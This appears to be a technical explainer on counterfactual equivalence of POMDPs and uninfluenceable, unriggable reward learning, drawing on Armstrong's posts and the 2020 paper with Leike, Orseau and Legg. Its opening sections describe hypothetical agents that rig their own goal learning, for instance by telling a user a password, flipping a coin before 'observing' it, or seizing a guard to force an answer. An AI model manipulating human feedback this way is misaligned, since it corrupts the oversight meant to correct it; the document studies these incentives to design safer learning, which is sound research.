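# Counterfactual equivalence of POMDPs and uninfluenceable reward learning

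## Agents that learn their reward function while acting

Two models of an agent's environment are counterfactually equivalent if they agree on what the agent will see and on what it would have seen had it acted differently. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea in 2017 and 2018. It gives a precise meaning to "learning a fact that the agent cannot change". Armstrong mainly applied it to the case where that fact is the agent's own goal. A process for learning goals is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on which environment the agent is in.

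Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, receives observations and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function determines how much reward the agent receives, and writing a good one is hard. Designers usually start with a simple stand-in, watch the agent find an easy behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted, and then patch the function. Many researchers have therefore turned to agents that learn the reward function, for instance from human demonstrations or from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour.

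Learning the reward function and maximising it are usually separate stages. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, studied an agent that does both at once, over a single "life". If one candidate reward function is easy to satisfy and another is hard, an agent that maximises whichever function it ends up with will score higher with the easy one, so it has a reason to steer its own learning. Human feedback, which was supposed to correct the agent, becomes something else for it to optimise. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password. The algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

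Armstrong (2015) described the underlying conflict earlier, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Agents that learn their values interactively must follow their current values while acquiring new ones, which gives them a motive to manipulate the learning process.

Steering can be hard to tell apart from learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, illustrates this with a coin that someone flips and leaves on a rock. The agent may visit the coin in an hour's time, for a few minutes, and wants to know how likely it is to show heads an hour after that. The agent can reasonably start at one half and update on its last look at the coin, which is ordinary learning from evidence. But it can also turn the coin over, and the starting probability and update rule stay the same if it does. If heads stands for the easier reward function, the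 agent has an incentive to set the coin to heads and then "observe" it.

A procedure that looks more careful can also fail. The same post imagines two guards, one truthful and one a liar, and an AI trying to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. The AI works out which guard is truthful and, once it is certain, asks that guard and treats the answer as final. Suppose the AI is almost certain that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake", but death would be much easier to maximise. Asking would commit the AI to cake, so it does better by leaving before it becomes certain, or by taking control of the guard and forcing it to say "death". The AI has time to do either because the procedure requires no update until it is certain.

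### The formal model

To say which procedures have this defect, we need a model of the agent and its environment. A standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step, the world is in some state that the agent cannot see. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent then receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the new state.

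Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, writes a POMDP without rewards as $\mu = (S, A, \mathcal{O}, T, O, T_0)$, where

- $S$, $A$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are finite sets of states, actions and observations,
- $T_0(s_0)$ is the probability that the world starts in state $s_0$,
- $T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$ is the probability of moving to state $s_t$ after action $a_t$ in state $s_{t-1}$,
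- $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of observing $o_t$ in state $s_t$.

A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, $h_t = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_to_t$. A complete history $h_n$ covers all $n$ turns of the agent's life. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to each action after each history. Policy and POMDP together fix how likely any history is:

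$$P(h_t \mid \pi, \mu) = \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_t} T_0(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,T(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\,O(o_k \mid s_k).$$

Each term is the probability of one sequence of hidden states together with the actions and observations in $h_t$. The agent never learns which sequence occurred, so the formula sums over all possible sequences.

The 2020 paper does without hidden states. There an environment $\mu$ is simply a probability $P(o \mid ha, \mu)$ for the next observation $o$, given the history $h$ and the new action $a$, and it may depend on the whole of the past. Any POMDP yields such an environment once one has summed over its states. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$, a probability for each environment in some set $\mathcal{M}$, and updates by Bayes' rule:

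$$P(\mu \mid h, \xi) = \frac{P(h \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid \xi)}{P(h \mid \xi)}.$$

Here $P(h \mid \mu)$ is the probability of seeing the observations in $h$ if the agent takes the actions in $h$, and $P(h \mid \xi)$ is the average of this probability over the prior.

In the 2017 post, a reward function assigns a number to each observation, and the agent adds these up over its life. Armstrong and colleagues instead define a reward function $R$ as assigning one number, $R(h_n)$, to each complete history. This definition includes the older one, since a sum of rewards over a life is also one number per complete history.

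A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule does this, so it covers question-and-answer sessions, observation of human behaviour, and even an agent that writes down its favourite reward function and then reads it back. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong concedes that the word "learning" could be reserved for better-behaved rules, but he keeps the broad usage because people ordinarily call "ask your programmer" a learning process, even though it is very easy to manipulate.

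Armstrong wrote the 2017 post to set up notation for later posts, not to introduce a new formalism. When a commenter asked how its formalism differed from an earlier one, he replied that it "adds nothing" and that these formalisms are all much alike.

### What such an agent maximises

Suppose the agent has seen history $h_m$ and is considering policy $\pi$ for the rest of its life. The value of that policy is

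$$V(h_m, \rho, \pi, \xi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

By the end of a complete history, the agent has learned a probability for each reward function. The value of that history is the sum of the scores these functions give it, weighted by their learned probabilities. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the average of these values over all complete histories that are still possible, weighted by how likely $\pi$ makes each one.

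The idea is older than these texts. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* describes a 2011 design by Dewey in which the agent considers every possible future history and evaluates each one using the utility functions it would have if that history occurred.

The policy $\pi$ occurs only in the first factor, but the history $h_n$ occurs in all three. By choosing a policy, the agent shifts probability from some histories to others, and a history can be attractive for two different reasons. It may contain behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, or it may lead the learning process to a reward function under which scoring well is easy. The formula does not separate the two. One can fold the inner sum into a single function, $R^\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R(h_n)$, and the agent is then an ordinary maximiser of $R^\rho$. Armstrong and colleagues remark that one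 cannot tell from $R^\rho$ whether the agent can influence its learning, so they criticise the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour.

Scoring plans by the reward function the agent will have learned at the end keeps the standard the same at every step. If the agent scored plans by its current beliefs instead, the standard would change as it learned. An agent undecided between two goals would make a plan that serves both, then drop half of it as soon as it learned something that favored one of them. Foreseeing this, it would have a reason to restrict its own later choices in advance.

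### A child asks for career advice

In the 2020 paper's running example, a child must become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent, and the first answer is final.

There is one turn, so $n = 1$. The actions are $M$ (ask the mother) and $F$ (ask the father), and the observations are $B$ ("banker") and $D$ ("doctor"). The four possible histories are $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. The learning process assigns probability 1 to the banker reward function $R_B$ after $MB$ or $FB$, and to the doctor reward function $R_D$ after $MD$ or $FD$. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the example sets $R_B = 10$ and $R_D = 1$ after every history.

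Each parent can answer "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds. Armstrong and colleagues consider three priors over these worlds, referred to here as the uniform, agreement and split priors. Under the uniform prior, all four worlds are equally likely. Under the agreement prior, the child knows that the parents will give the same answer but not which one. Under the split prior, the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".

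| World | Mother says | Father says | Uniform prior | Agreement prior | Split prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | banker | banker | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| BD | banker | doctor | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| DB | doctor | banker | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | doctor | doctor | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

With a single turn, the value formula reduces to ten times the chance of hearing "banker" plus one times the chance of hearing "doctor". Under the uniform prior the mother says "banker" in worlds BB and BD, so with probability $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$, and asking her is worth

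$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 5.5.$$

The father says "banker" in BB and DB, again with probability 1/2, so asking him is also worth 5.5. Asking either parent is worth 5.5 under the agreement prior too. The child therefore has no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other.

Under the split prior the sums come out differently:

$$V(M) = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 1 = 10, \qquad V(F) = 0 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = 1.$$

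The child asks the mother. The extra nine points come entirely from having $R_B$ instead of $R_D$, since $R_B$ gives 10 and $R_D$ gives 1 after every history. A child that asked the mother with probability $q$ would become a banker with probability $q$ and receive $10q + (1-q) = 1 + 9q$ on average. It can therefore set its chance of becoming a banker anywhere between 0 and 1, and its average reward is highest at 1.

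The child also learns nothing about the world by asking, because it was already certain that it was in world BD. Its goal was undecided before it asked and is settled afterwards, so the child chose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

The uniform and agreement priors give the same values, but they differ in whether the child's choice of parent can affect the career. Under the agreement prior, the career is the same whichever parent the child asks. Under the uniform prior, the parents disagree with probability one half (worlds BD and DB), and in those worlds the choice of parent decides the career, though the child cannot tell in advance which parent will lead to which career. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the learning process is riggable under the split prior, unriggable but influenceable under the uniform prior, and uninfluenceable under the agreement prior.

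### The texts

On 2 June 2017 Armstrong published a batch of short posts on these ideas, now on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One post sets out the POMDP notation, lists Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau as collaborators, and announces a conference presentation. Another, *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, sketches what it means to ask, within a POMDP, what would have happened after other actions. It also gives a first definition of counterfactual equivalence, but leaves the details to a "final paper". A third, *Uninfluenceable agents*, uses that definition to specify when an agent cannot influence the result of its own learning. An agent meets this condition if there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which that result depends only on the initial state.

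In January 2018 Armstrong released a single-author paper on POMDPs. It defines counterfactual equivalence more fully and proves that every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent, for any finite number of turns, to one in which only the initial state is uncertain. The paper does not involve rewards or use the word "uninfluenceable", and its closest term is "pure learning process".

The 2020 paper, which Armstrong wrote with Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg, all three then at DeepMind, reintroduced rewards. It appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. The June 2017 posts had already distinguished riggable from influenceable learning, and the 2020 paper adds the parent example, theorems connecting the two properties, and experiments with simulated agents. It gives a new definition of "uninfluenceable" that uses the environment instead of POMDPs. The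 published version cites neither the 2018 paper nor the June 2017 posts, so a reader who starts there will not come across counterfactual equivalence. In a 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong retold the parent example with a robot in place of the child and asked what happens if the robot finds a parent's diary first.

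## Counterfactual equivalence and the deterministic form of a POMDP

In the parent example, the uniform prior amounts to flipping a separate coin for each parent's answer, and the agreement prior to flipping one coin for both. The two cases differ only in what the other parent would have said, which a child who asks only one parent never learns. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines a relation between environments under which these cases are equivalent, and a stricter one under which they are not.

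### What a single agent can detect

As a POMDP, the separate-coins case has five states: a starting state, and one state for each combination of parent and answer. Asking the mother leads to "mother said banker" or "mother said doctor" with probability 1/2 each, and asking the father works the same way. The one-coin case has two starting states, each with probability 1/2, which look identical to the child. In one, both parents will say "banker", and in the other, both will say "doctor". Nothing after the start is random. Armstrong's example has the same structure, with two unnamed actions and four outcomes.

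Armstrong compares two environments $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ only if they have the same actions and observations, though their hidden states may differ. They are $m$-equivalent if, for every policy $\pi$ and all histories $h_t$ and $h_{t'}$ of at most $m$ turns,

$$\mu(h_{t'} \mid h_t, \pi) = \mu^*(h_{t'} \mid h_t, \pi).$$

They are equivalent if this holds for every $m$. An agent cannot work out which of two equivalent environments it is in, however it acts. The separate-coins and one-coin environments are equivalent because a child who asks once hears each answer with probability 1/2 in both.

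### Several agents in the same environment

We can see the difference by comparing two children in the same world, one who asks the mother and one who asks the father. When the world contains chance, we need to define "the same world". Armstrong settles every chance event in advance, so that both children face the same results.

An environment policy of length $m$ is a complete list of these results, $e = (\widehat T_0, \widehat T, \widehat O)$. Here $\widehat T_0$ is the initial state, $\widehat T(s,a,i)$ is the state that follows if an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ on turn $i$, and $\widehat O(s,i)$ is what an agent observes on arriving in state $s$ on turn $i$. The list has an entry for every state, action and turn, including those that no agent ever reaches. Each entry is an independent draw from the POMDP's own probabilities, so the probability of the whole list is a product:

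$$\mu(e) = T_0(\widehat T_0)\prod_{s,\,a,\,1\le i\le m} T\big(\widehat T(s,a,i)\mid s,a\big)\prod_{s,\,0\le i\le m} O\big(\widehat O(s,i)\mid s\big).$$

A single agent cannot tell that the list exists. On each turn it uses one transition entry and one observation entry, and because entries are indexed by the turn number $i$, it never uses the same one twice. Each result therefore looks like a new random draw with the right probabilities. Without $i$, an agent that returned to an earlier state and repeated its action would get the same result again. But two agents that take the same action in the same state on the same turn use the same entries, so they move to the same next state and see the same thing.

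Two environments are $m$-counterfactually equivalent if they agree on every joint probability of this kind. Take any number $n$ of agents, give agent $i$ a policy $\pi_i$, and pick a history $h^{(i)}$ of at most $m$ turns for each. Then the condition is

$$\sum_{e} \mu(e)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu\big(h^{(i)}\mid e,\pi_i\big) = \sum_{e^*} \mu^*(e^*)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu^*\big(h^{(i)}\mid e^*,\pi_i\big).$$

Each side is the probability that all $n$ agents see their assigned histories when they share one environment policy.

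In the separate-coins environment, there are four possible environment policies, one for each pair of answers, and each has probability 1/4. Only one has the mother saying "banker" and the father saying "doctor", so the probability that one child sees $MB$ while the other sees $FD$ is 1/4. In the one-coin environment, the only possible environment policies are "both banker" and "both doctor". Neither produces both $MB$ and $FD$, so this joint probability is 0, and the environments are not counterfactually equivalent.

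Counterfactual equivalence here depends on whether the parents share a coin, not on when the coin is flipped. Armstrong's example includes a third environment that, translated to the parents, decides the mother's answer before the child asks and leaves the father's answer to chance afterwards. All four pairs of answers still have probability 1/4, so this environment is counterfactually equivalent to the one with separate coins.

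Counterfactual equivalence implies equivalence. With $n=1$, the condition reduces to $\mu(h\mid\pi)=\mu^*(h\mid\pi)$ for every history and policy. If $h_{t'}$ continues $h_t$, then

$$\mu(h_{t'}\mid h_t,\pi)=\frac{\mu(h_{t'}\mid\pi)}{\mu(h_t\mid\pi)},$$

and both parts of this fraction are the same in the two environments. If $h_{t'}$ contradicts $h_t$, the conditional probability is zero in both. The parents show that the implication does not run the other way.

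### Moving all chance to the start

Armstrong's main theorem concerns deterministic POMDPs, in which only the initial state is uncertain. For every environment $\mu$ and every number of turns $m$, there is a deterministic POMDP $\mu^*$ that is $m$-counterfactually equivalent to $\mu$. The proof builds $\mu^*$ by putting the whole environment policy into the hidden state:

1. A state of $\mu^*$ is a triple $(s, e, i)$: a state of the old environment, an environment policy and a turn counter that runs from 0 to $m$.
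2. The initial state is $(\widehat T_0, e, 0)$ with probability $\mu(e)$. This is the only random draw in $\mu^*$.
3. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $(s,e,i)$, the world moves to $(\widehat T(s,a,i+1),\,e,\,i+1)$. The next state comes from the list, the counter goes up by one, and $e$ stays the same. (Armstrong writes $i$ instead of $i+1$ inside $\widehat T$, which would call for an entry for turn 0 that the list does not have. The slip does not affect the result.)
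4. In state $(s,e,i)$ the agent observes $\widehat O(s,i)$.

If an agent that starts in $(\widehat T_0,e,0)$ and an agent in the old environment whose chance events follow $e$ take the same actions, they see the same observations. A policy depends only on past actions and observations, so under any given policy, each history has the same probability for both agents. The initial state $(\widehat T_0,e,0)$ also has the same probability in $\mu^*$ as $e$ has in $\mu$, so the two sides of the condition for counterfactual equivalence are sums of the same terms.

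An agent that knows how $\mu^*$ works only has left to learn which state it started in, and no action can change that. The theorem matters for reward learning because it separates the facts an agent discovers from the ones it causes, even in an environment that is random at every step.

The construction is extremely wasteful. In the separate-coins environment there are five states and two actions, so ten state-action pairs. For a single turn, that gives $5\times5^{10}$ environment policies, counting only initial states and transitions. Multiplying by five states and two values of the counter gives

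$$5\times 5^{11}\times 2 = 488{,}281{,}250$$

states, which is Armstrong's figure. It leaves out the observation functions, because in the paper's example the agent simply sees the state. The definition of an environment policy does include them, though, and five possible observations at five states and two times would multiply the total by another $5^{10}$, or almost ten million.

Eight states are enough: four initial states, one for each pair of answers, and four final states, which record which parent the child asked and what it heard. Only 12 states of the enormous construction can ever occur, namely the four initial states and two successors of each. Merging successors that record the same parent and answer reduces the 12 to eight. The four initial states correspond to the worlds BB, BD, DB and DD that Armstrong and colleagues use in the 2020 paper.

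### An unlimited number of turns

The number of states grows with $m$, and Armstrong wrongly remarks that the deterministic environment has countably many states as $m$ goes to infinity. A counterexample is an environment that shows the agent the result of a fair coin flip on every turn. In a deterministic version, the initial state and the agent's policy must together fix the whole infinite sequence of results. If there are countably many initial states, at least one has some positive probability $p$, because countably many zeros cannot add up to one. The sequence that follows from that state has probability at least $p$. But the chance that $k$ fair flips match any given sequence is $2^{-k}$, which falls below $p$ once $k$ is large enough. So no deterministic POMDP with countably many states is equivalent to this environment over unlimited turns, let alone counterfactually equivalent. The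 theorem is unaffected because it covers only finite $m$.

An older construction handles unlimited turns by using uncountably many states. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first appeared in 2000) converts any POMDP into one with deterministic transitions. It uses a function $g$ that takes a state, an action and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the next state with the right probabilities. A state of the new POMDP is $(s,p_1,p_2,\dots)$, where $s$ is a state of the original POMDP and the $p_i$ are an infinite sequence of random numbers drawn at the start. After action $a$ the world moves to $(g(s,a,p_1),p_2,p_3,\dots)$, so each step uses up one number.

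Ng and Jordan's method for finding good policies draws a limited number of initial states, which they call scenarios, and evaluates every candidate policy on the same ones. This fixes the randomness in advance, so searching for the best policy becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. The method only requires each policy to have the same expected reward in the new POMDP as in the old one. Their conversion guarantees this, but not counterfactual equivalence.

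In the example of the parents, three different choices of $g$ give each parent the right probabilities but relate their answers differently. Suppose $g$ returns "banker" for the mother whenever $p_1$ is below 1/2. If $g$ uses the same rule for the father, the parents always agree. If it returns "banker" for the father whenever $p_1$ is above 1/2, they always disagree. If it returns "banker" for the father when $p_1$ is in the first or third quarter of $[0,1]$, their answers are independent. Ng and Jordan note that many functions $g$ can represent the same POMDP, and they leave the choice to the user.

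Planning researchers study deterministic POMDPs in their own right. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2012), which dates from a 2009 conference, gives the example of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the secret word is unknown but determines the response to every guess. Bonet describes these models as less general than POMDPs. This is consistent with Armstrong's theorem, because the theorem covers only finitely many turns and the equivalent deterministic POMDP may need vastly more states. With a fixed finite set of states, a deterministic POMDP cannot keep producing fresh coin flips forever.

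The growth in states is also a practical problem. In *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs*, Schutz, You and colleagues plan routes for a robot in a forest where some paths may be blocked. The initial state must specify which of the uncertain paths are blocked, and each can be blocked independently of the others, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of uncertain paths. Converting a POMDP to deterministic form can clarify what the agent can learn, but it does not generally make the problem easier to solve.

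### The 2017 definition

Armstrong's first definition of counterfactuals, from June 2017, handled chance differently. Suppose the agent has seen history $h_n$ and asks what would have happened if it had acted differently after turn $t$. The 2017 rule gives an alternative history $h'$, which shares the first $t$ turns $h_t$, the probability

$$\sum_{s}\mu(s_t=s\mid h_n)\,\mu(h'\mid h_t,\,s_t=s).$$

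The agent uses everything it has seen to estimate the hidden state at the point where the actual and counterfactual histories diverge. It then simulates the environment forward from that state, drawing new random outcomes. Two environments were counterfactually equivalent, in the 2017 sense, if this procedure gave the same results in both for every counterfactual. The procedure makes sense only when the counterfactual action differs from the actual one. If it were applied to the same action, a coin that had just landed heads would have an even chance of having landed tails.

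The 2017 and 2018 rules agree in the parents example. If the child has heard "banker" from the mother, both rules give probability 1/2 that the father would have said "doctor" when separate coins determine the parents' answers, and probability 0 when one coin determines both.

The 2017 and 2018 rules give different answers when two actions lead to the same state. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and both actions lead to the same room, where it waits on the second turn while someone flips a coin. The agent goes left and sees heads. What would it have seen had it gone right? Under the 2017 rule, we return to the start and flip the coin again, so heads has probability 1/2. Under the 2018 rule, the agent would have been in the same state on the same turn and taken the same action. The same entry of the environment policy would therefore have determined the flip, so heads has probability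 1.

Armstrong's construction needs the 2018 rule to preserve counterfactuals. In the deterministic version of this environment, the initial state already contains the result of the flip, and the same result applies on both paths. Seeing heads on the left reveals that result, so even the 2017 rule gives heads probability 1 on the right, whereas it gives 1/2 in the original environment. A longer list, with a separate entry for every sequence of actions leading up to each state, would fix this but would need still more states.

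Which rule is better depends on whether the agent's choice to go left or right affects the person flipping the coin. If it has no effect, the 2018 answer seems natural. If it changes when or how the person flips, even slightly, a fresh flip may be closer to the truth. The POMDP's transition probabilities are the same in either case.

### Why observed frequencies do not settle counterfactuals

Research on causality studies a general form of this problem. A structural causal model describes a system with deterministic functions and independent random inputs, called noise variables. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber et al., 2018) shows how to write any POMDP this way. The next state becomes $S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t)$, where the noise $U_t$ is the only source of randomness in the transition. To answer a counterfactual question, one infers the noise from what happened, changes the agent's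 actions, and recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise. An environment policy plays the same role as the noise.

Buesing and colleagues used such counterfactuals to train agents on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and most of the board is hidden at any moment. The full board and the agent's move determine the result, so the counterfactuals did not depend on any randomness in the transitions.

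Once transitions are random, the choice of $f$ matters. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes. One action produces them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Either action can be simulated by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and drawing a uniform random number $U$. Suppose the agent took the first action and got outcome 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, $U$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the second action would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, $U$ lies in the same range, but the second action would have produced outcome 4. Both orders give every action the right probabilities, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

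Oberst and Sontag responded by ruling out implausible models. Under the first order, for example, outcome 2 changes to outcome 3 even though the second action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. They proposed a condition, counterfactual stability, which allows a change to a different outcome only if that outcome's probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome. They also gave a model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, picks the outcome with the highest total, and reuses the same random numbers for every action.

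In the parents example, this choice can determine whether the child's career depends on which parent it asks. Suppose the state after an answer records only "banker" or "doctor", and not who said it. Both parents have the same probabilities, so in the Gumbel-max model the same random numbers always produce the same answer, and which parent the child asks cannot affect its career. Armstrong's environment policy has separate entries for asking the mother and asking the father, so their answers are independent and asking a different parent can lead to a different career. A child that asks once sees the same frequencies in both versions.

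Armstrong's rule of sharing chance by state, action and turn is therefore a modelling choice. It isn't restrictive, since anyone who thinks the parents share a coin can put that coin in the initial state. But they would need evidence of the coin from a source other than the transition probabilities.

More recently, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) consider many models instead of choosing one, in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They study MDPs, which are POMDPs whose state the agent can see. Each value of their noise variable is a complete map from states and actions to next states, so there are $|S|^{|S|\times|A|}$ values. Such a map is the same as the transition entries for one turn of an environment policy. Armstrong multiplies the probabilities of a map's entries to get the map's probability. Lally and colleagues consider every probability distribution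 over the maps that reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities, and find the lowest and highest counterfactual probability these distributions allow.

In one example from Lally and colleagues, a state leads to two others with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. After a transition is observed from a different state, each counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65, while Armstrong's independent entries would leave them at 0.4 and 0.6. Lally and colleagues narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and a further condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome must not make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not must not become more likely. In this example, the two assumptions yield exactly 0.4 and 0.6. In general some range remains, and the agent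 can choose the policy with the best worst case within it.

These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known, but in practice people often estimate them from limited data, such as patients' records. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to MDPs in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. A change of treatment that would have saved a patient according to the best estimate may fail under other probabilities that the data also support, so the paper looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have worked in every case.

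## Which learning processes an agent can influence

In a deterministic POMDP, an agent that knows how its environment works has only its starting state left to discover. Armstrong used this to define a kind of learning that concerns the world and not the agent's own choices. Take a rule $P$ that attaches a number between 0 and 1 to every history of at most $m$ turns in an environment $\mu$. The rule is a pure learning process if there is a deterministic POMDP $\mu^*$, $m$-counterfactually equivalent to $\mu$, and constants $p_s$ between 0 and 1 such that

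$$P(h_t)=\sum_{s} p_s\,\mu^*(s_0=s\mid h_t).$$

Each possible starting state has a fixed number $p_s$. The history affects $P$ only by changing how likely each starting state is.

In the parent example with separate coins, the starting states are BB, BD, DB and DD. If $p_s=1$ for BB and BD and $p_s=0$ for DB and DD, then $P$ is the probability that the mother would say "banker". This probability is 1 after $MB$ and 0 after $MD$. It stays at 1/2 after $FB$ or $FD$, because the father's coin carries no information about the mother's.

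### Grouping the starting states

An environment has many deterministic, counterfactually equivalent versions, such as the 8-state and 488-million-state versions of the parent example. Armstrong proved that they all yield the same pure learning processes, so if the formula can produce $P$ in one version, it can produce $P$ in any other with suitable constants.

The proof groups starting states that no agent could tell apart. In a deterministic POMDP, a starting state $s$ and a deterministic policy fix the whole history. Let $f_s$ be the table that lists the history from $s$ under each deterministic policy. States with the same table form a group. If every deterministic policy is run separately from the same randomly drawn starting state, the resulting histories match $f_s$ if and only if that state is in the group of $s$. The probability of seeing all the histories in $f_s$ is therefore the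 total probability of the group. Counterfactual equivalence makes these joint probabilities equal in the two POMDPs, so matching groups are equally likely.

A history can rule out whole groups but never part of one. It is therefore enough to give each state in the new version the average constant of the matching group in the old version, weighted by probability. Suppose one version splits BB into a sunny state, with probability 3/16 and constant 1, and a rainy state, with probability 1/16 and constant 0.6, though the child never sees the weather. A version without weather gives BB the constant

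$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{16}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.6}{\tfrac14}=0.9,$$

and $P$ has the same value after every history.

Ordinary equivalence would not be enough. In the one-coin environment, the father's answer reveals the mother's, so $MB$ and $FB$ both imply that the starting state is BB. No single constant assigned to BB can give both 1 after $MB$ and 1/2 after $FB$.

### Definitions with rewards

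A pure learning process produces a single number, but an agent that learns its goal needs a probability for each reward function. Armstrong's 2017 definition of "uninfluenceable" covers this case by requiring a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which each starting state has its own probabilities for the reward functions. With two candidate reward functions, finitely many turns and the 2018 notion of counterfactual equivalence, this definition is equivalent to requiring that the probability of one of the reward functions be a pure learning process.

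Armstrong and colleagues put the environment in place of the starting state. A learning process $\rho$ is uninfluenceable, given a prior $\xi$ over a set of environments $\mathcal M$, if there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment and satisfies

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\,P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$$

for every reward function and complete history. The formula has the same shape as the 2018 one, but the verdict now depends on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. Suppose $\mathcal M$ contains a single environment in which each parent flips a coin when asked. The child is then certain of its environment throughout, so the right-hand side never changes, and even a process that listens only to the mother fails the test. It passes if $\mathcal M$ lists BB, BD, DB and DD as separate environments. Moving all chance to the start,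 as in the 2018 theorem, produces such a list.

A related framework by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter splits each observation into "data", which inform the agent about the reward function, and "states", to which the agent applies that function. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) matches the two approaches. The environment and the user's true reward function in Everitt and Hutter's framework together correspond to $\mu$ and $\eta$ here.

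### Learning that the agent cannot push

Uninfluenceable learning has a useful side effect. The average of an agent's future beliefs about its environment equals its present belief, whatever policy it follows. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the average of what the agent will learn about its reward is equally independent of the policy. Armstrong and colleagues made this a separate property, called unriggability. Write the expected reward function after a complete history as

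$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R.$$

This is itself a reward function, because one can add and scale reward functions like any others. The process is unriggable if, for every history $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for all policies $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning* relates unriggability to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent cannot expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a coin that has already landed determines which of two reward functions is correct, and the agent can choose whether to look at it. If it looks, it becomes certain of one function or the other, each with probability 1/2, and if it doesn't, it still assigns probability 1/2 to each. Its average belief is the same either way, so an agent with an unriggable process can still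 choose how much to learn. If the agent could also set the coin to heads, it could change that average, and the process would be riggable.

The agent hears "banker" with probability $P(BB)+P(BD)$ if it asks the mother and $P(BB)+P(DB)$ if it asks the father, so the process is unriggable exactly when $P(BD)=P(DB)$. This holds under the uniform and agreement priors, where the average reward function is $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ for either parent, but not under the split prior.

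The agreement prior also makes the process uninfluenceable, since $\eta$ can assign $R_B$ to world BB and $R_D$ to world DD. Under the uniform prior no such $\eta$ exists. After $MB$, the worlds BB and BD are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_B$, so

$$\tfrac12P(R_B\mid\eta,BB)+\tfrac12P(R_B\mid\eta,BD)=1.$$

Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and world BD must mean "banker". After $FD$, the worlds BD and DD are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_D$, so by the same reasoning BD must mean "doctor". This contradicts the first conclusion.

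The difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable learning matters when genuine feedback is slow. In Armstrong's 2017 example, an agent can wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. Either way, each of the two possible functions has probability 1/2. A process that learns from both actions is unriggable, but it lets the agent replace the human's answer with a coin flip. A process that learns only from the human is uninfluenceable.

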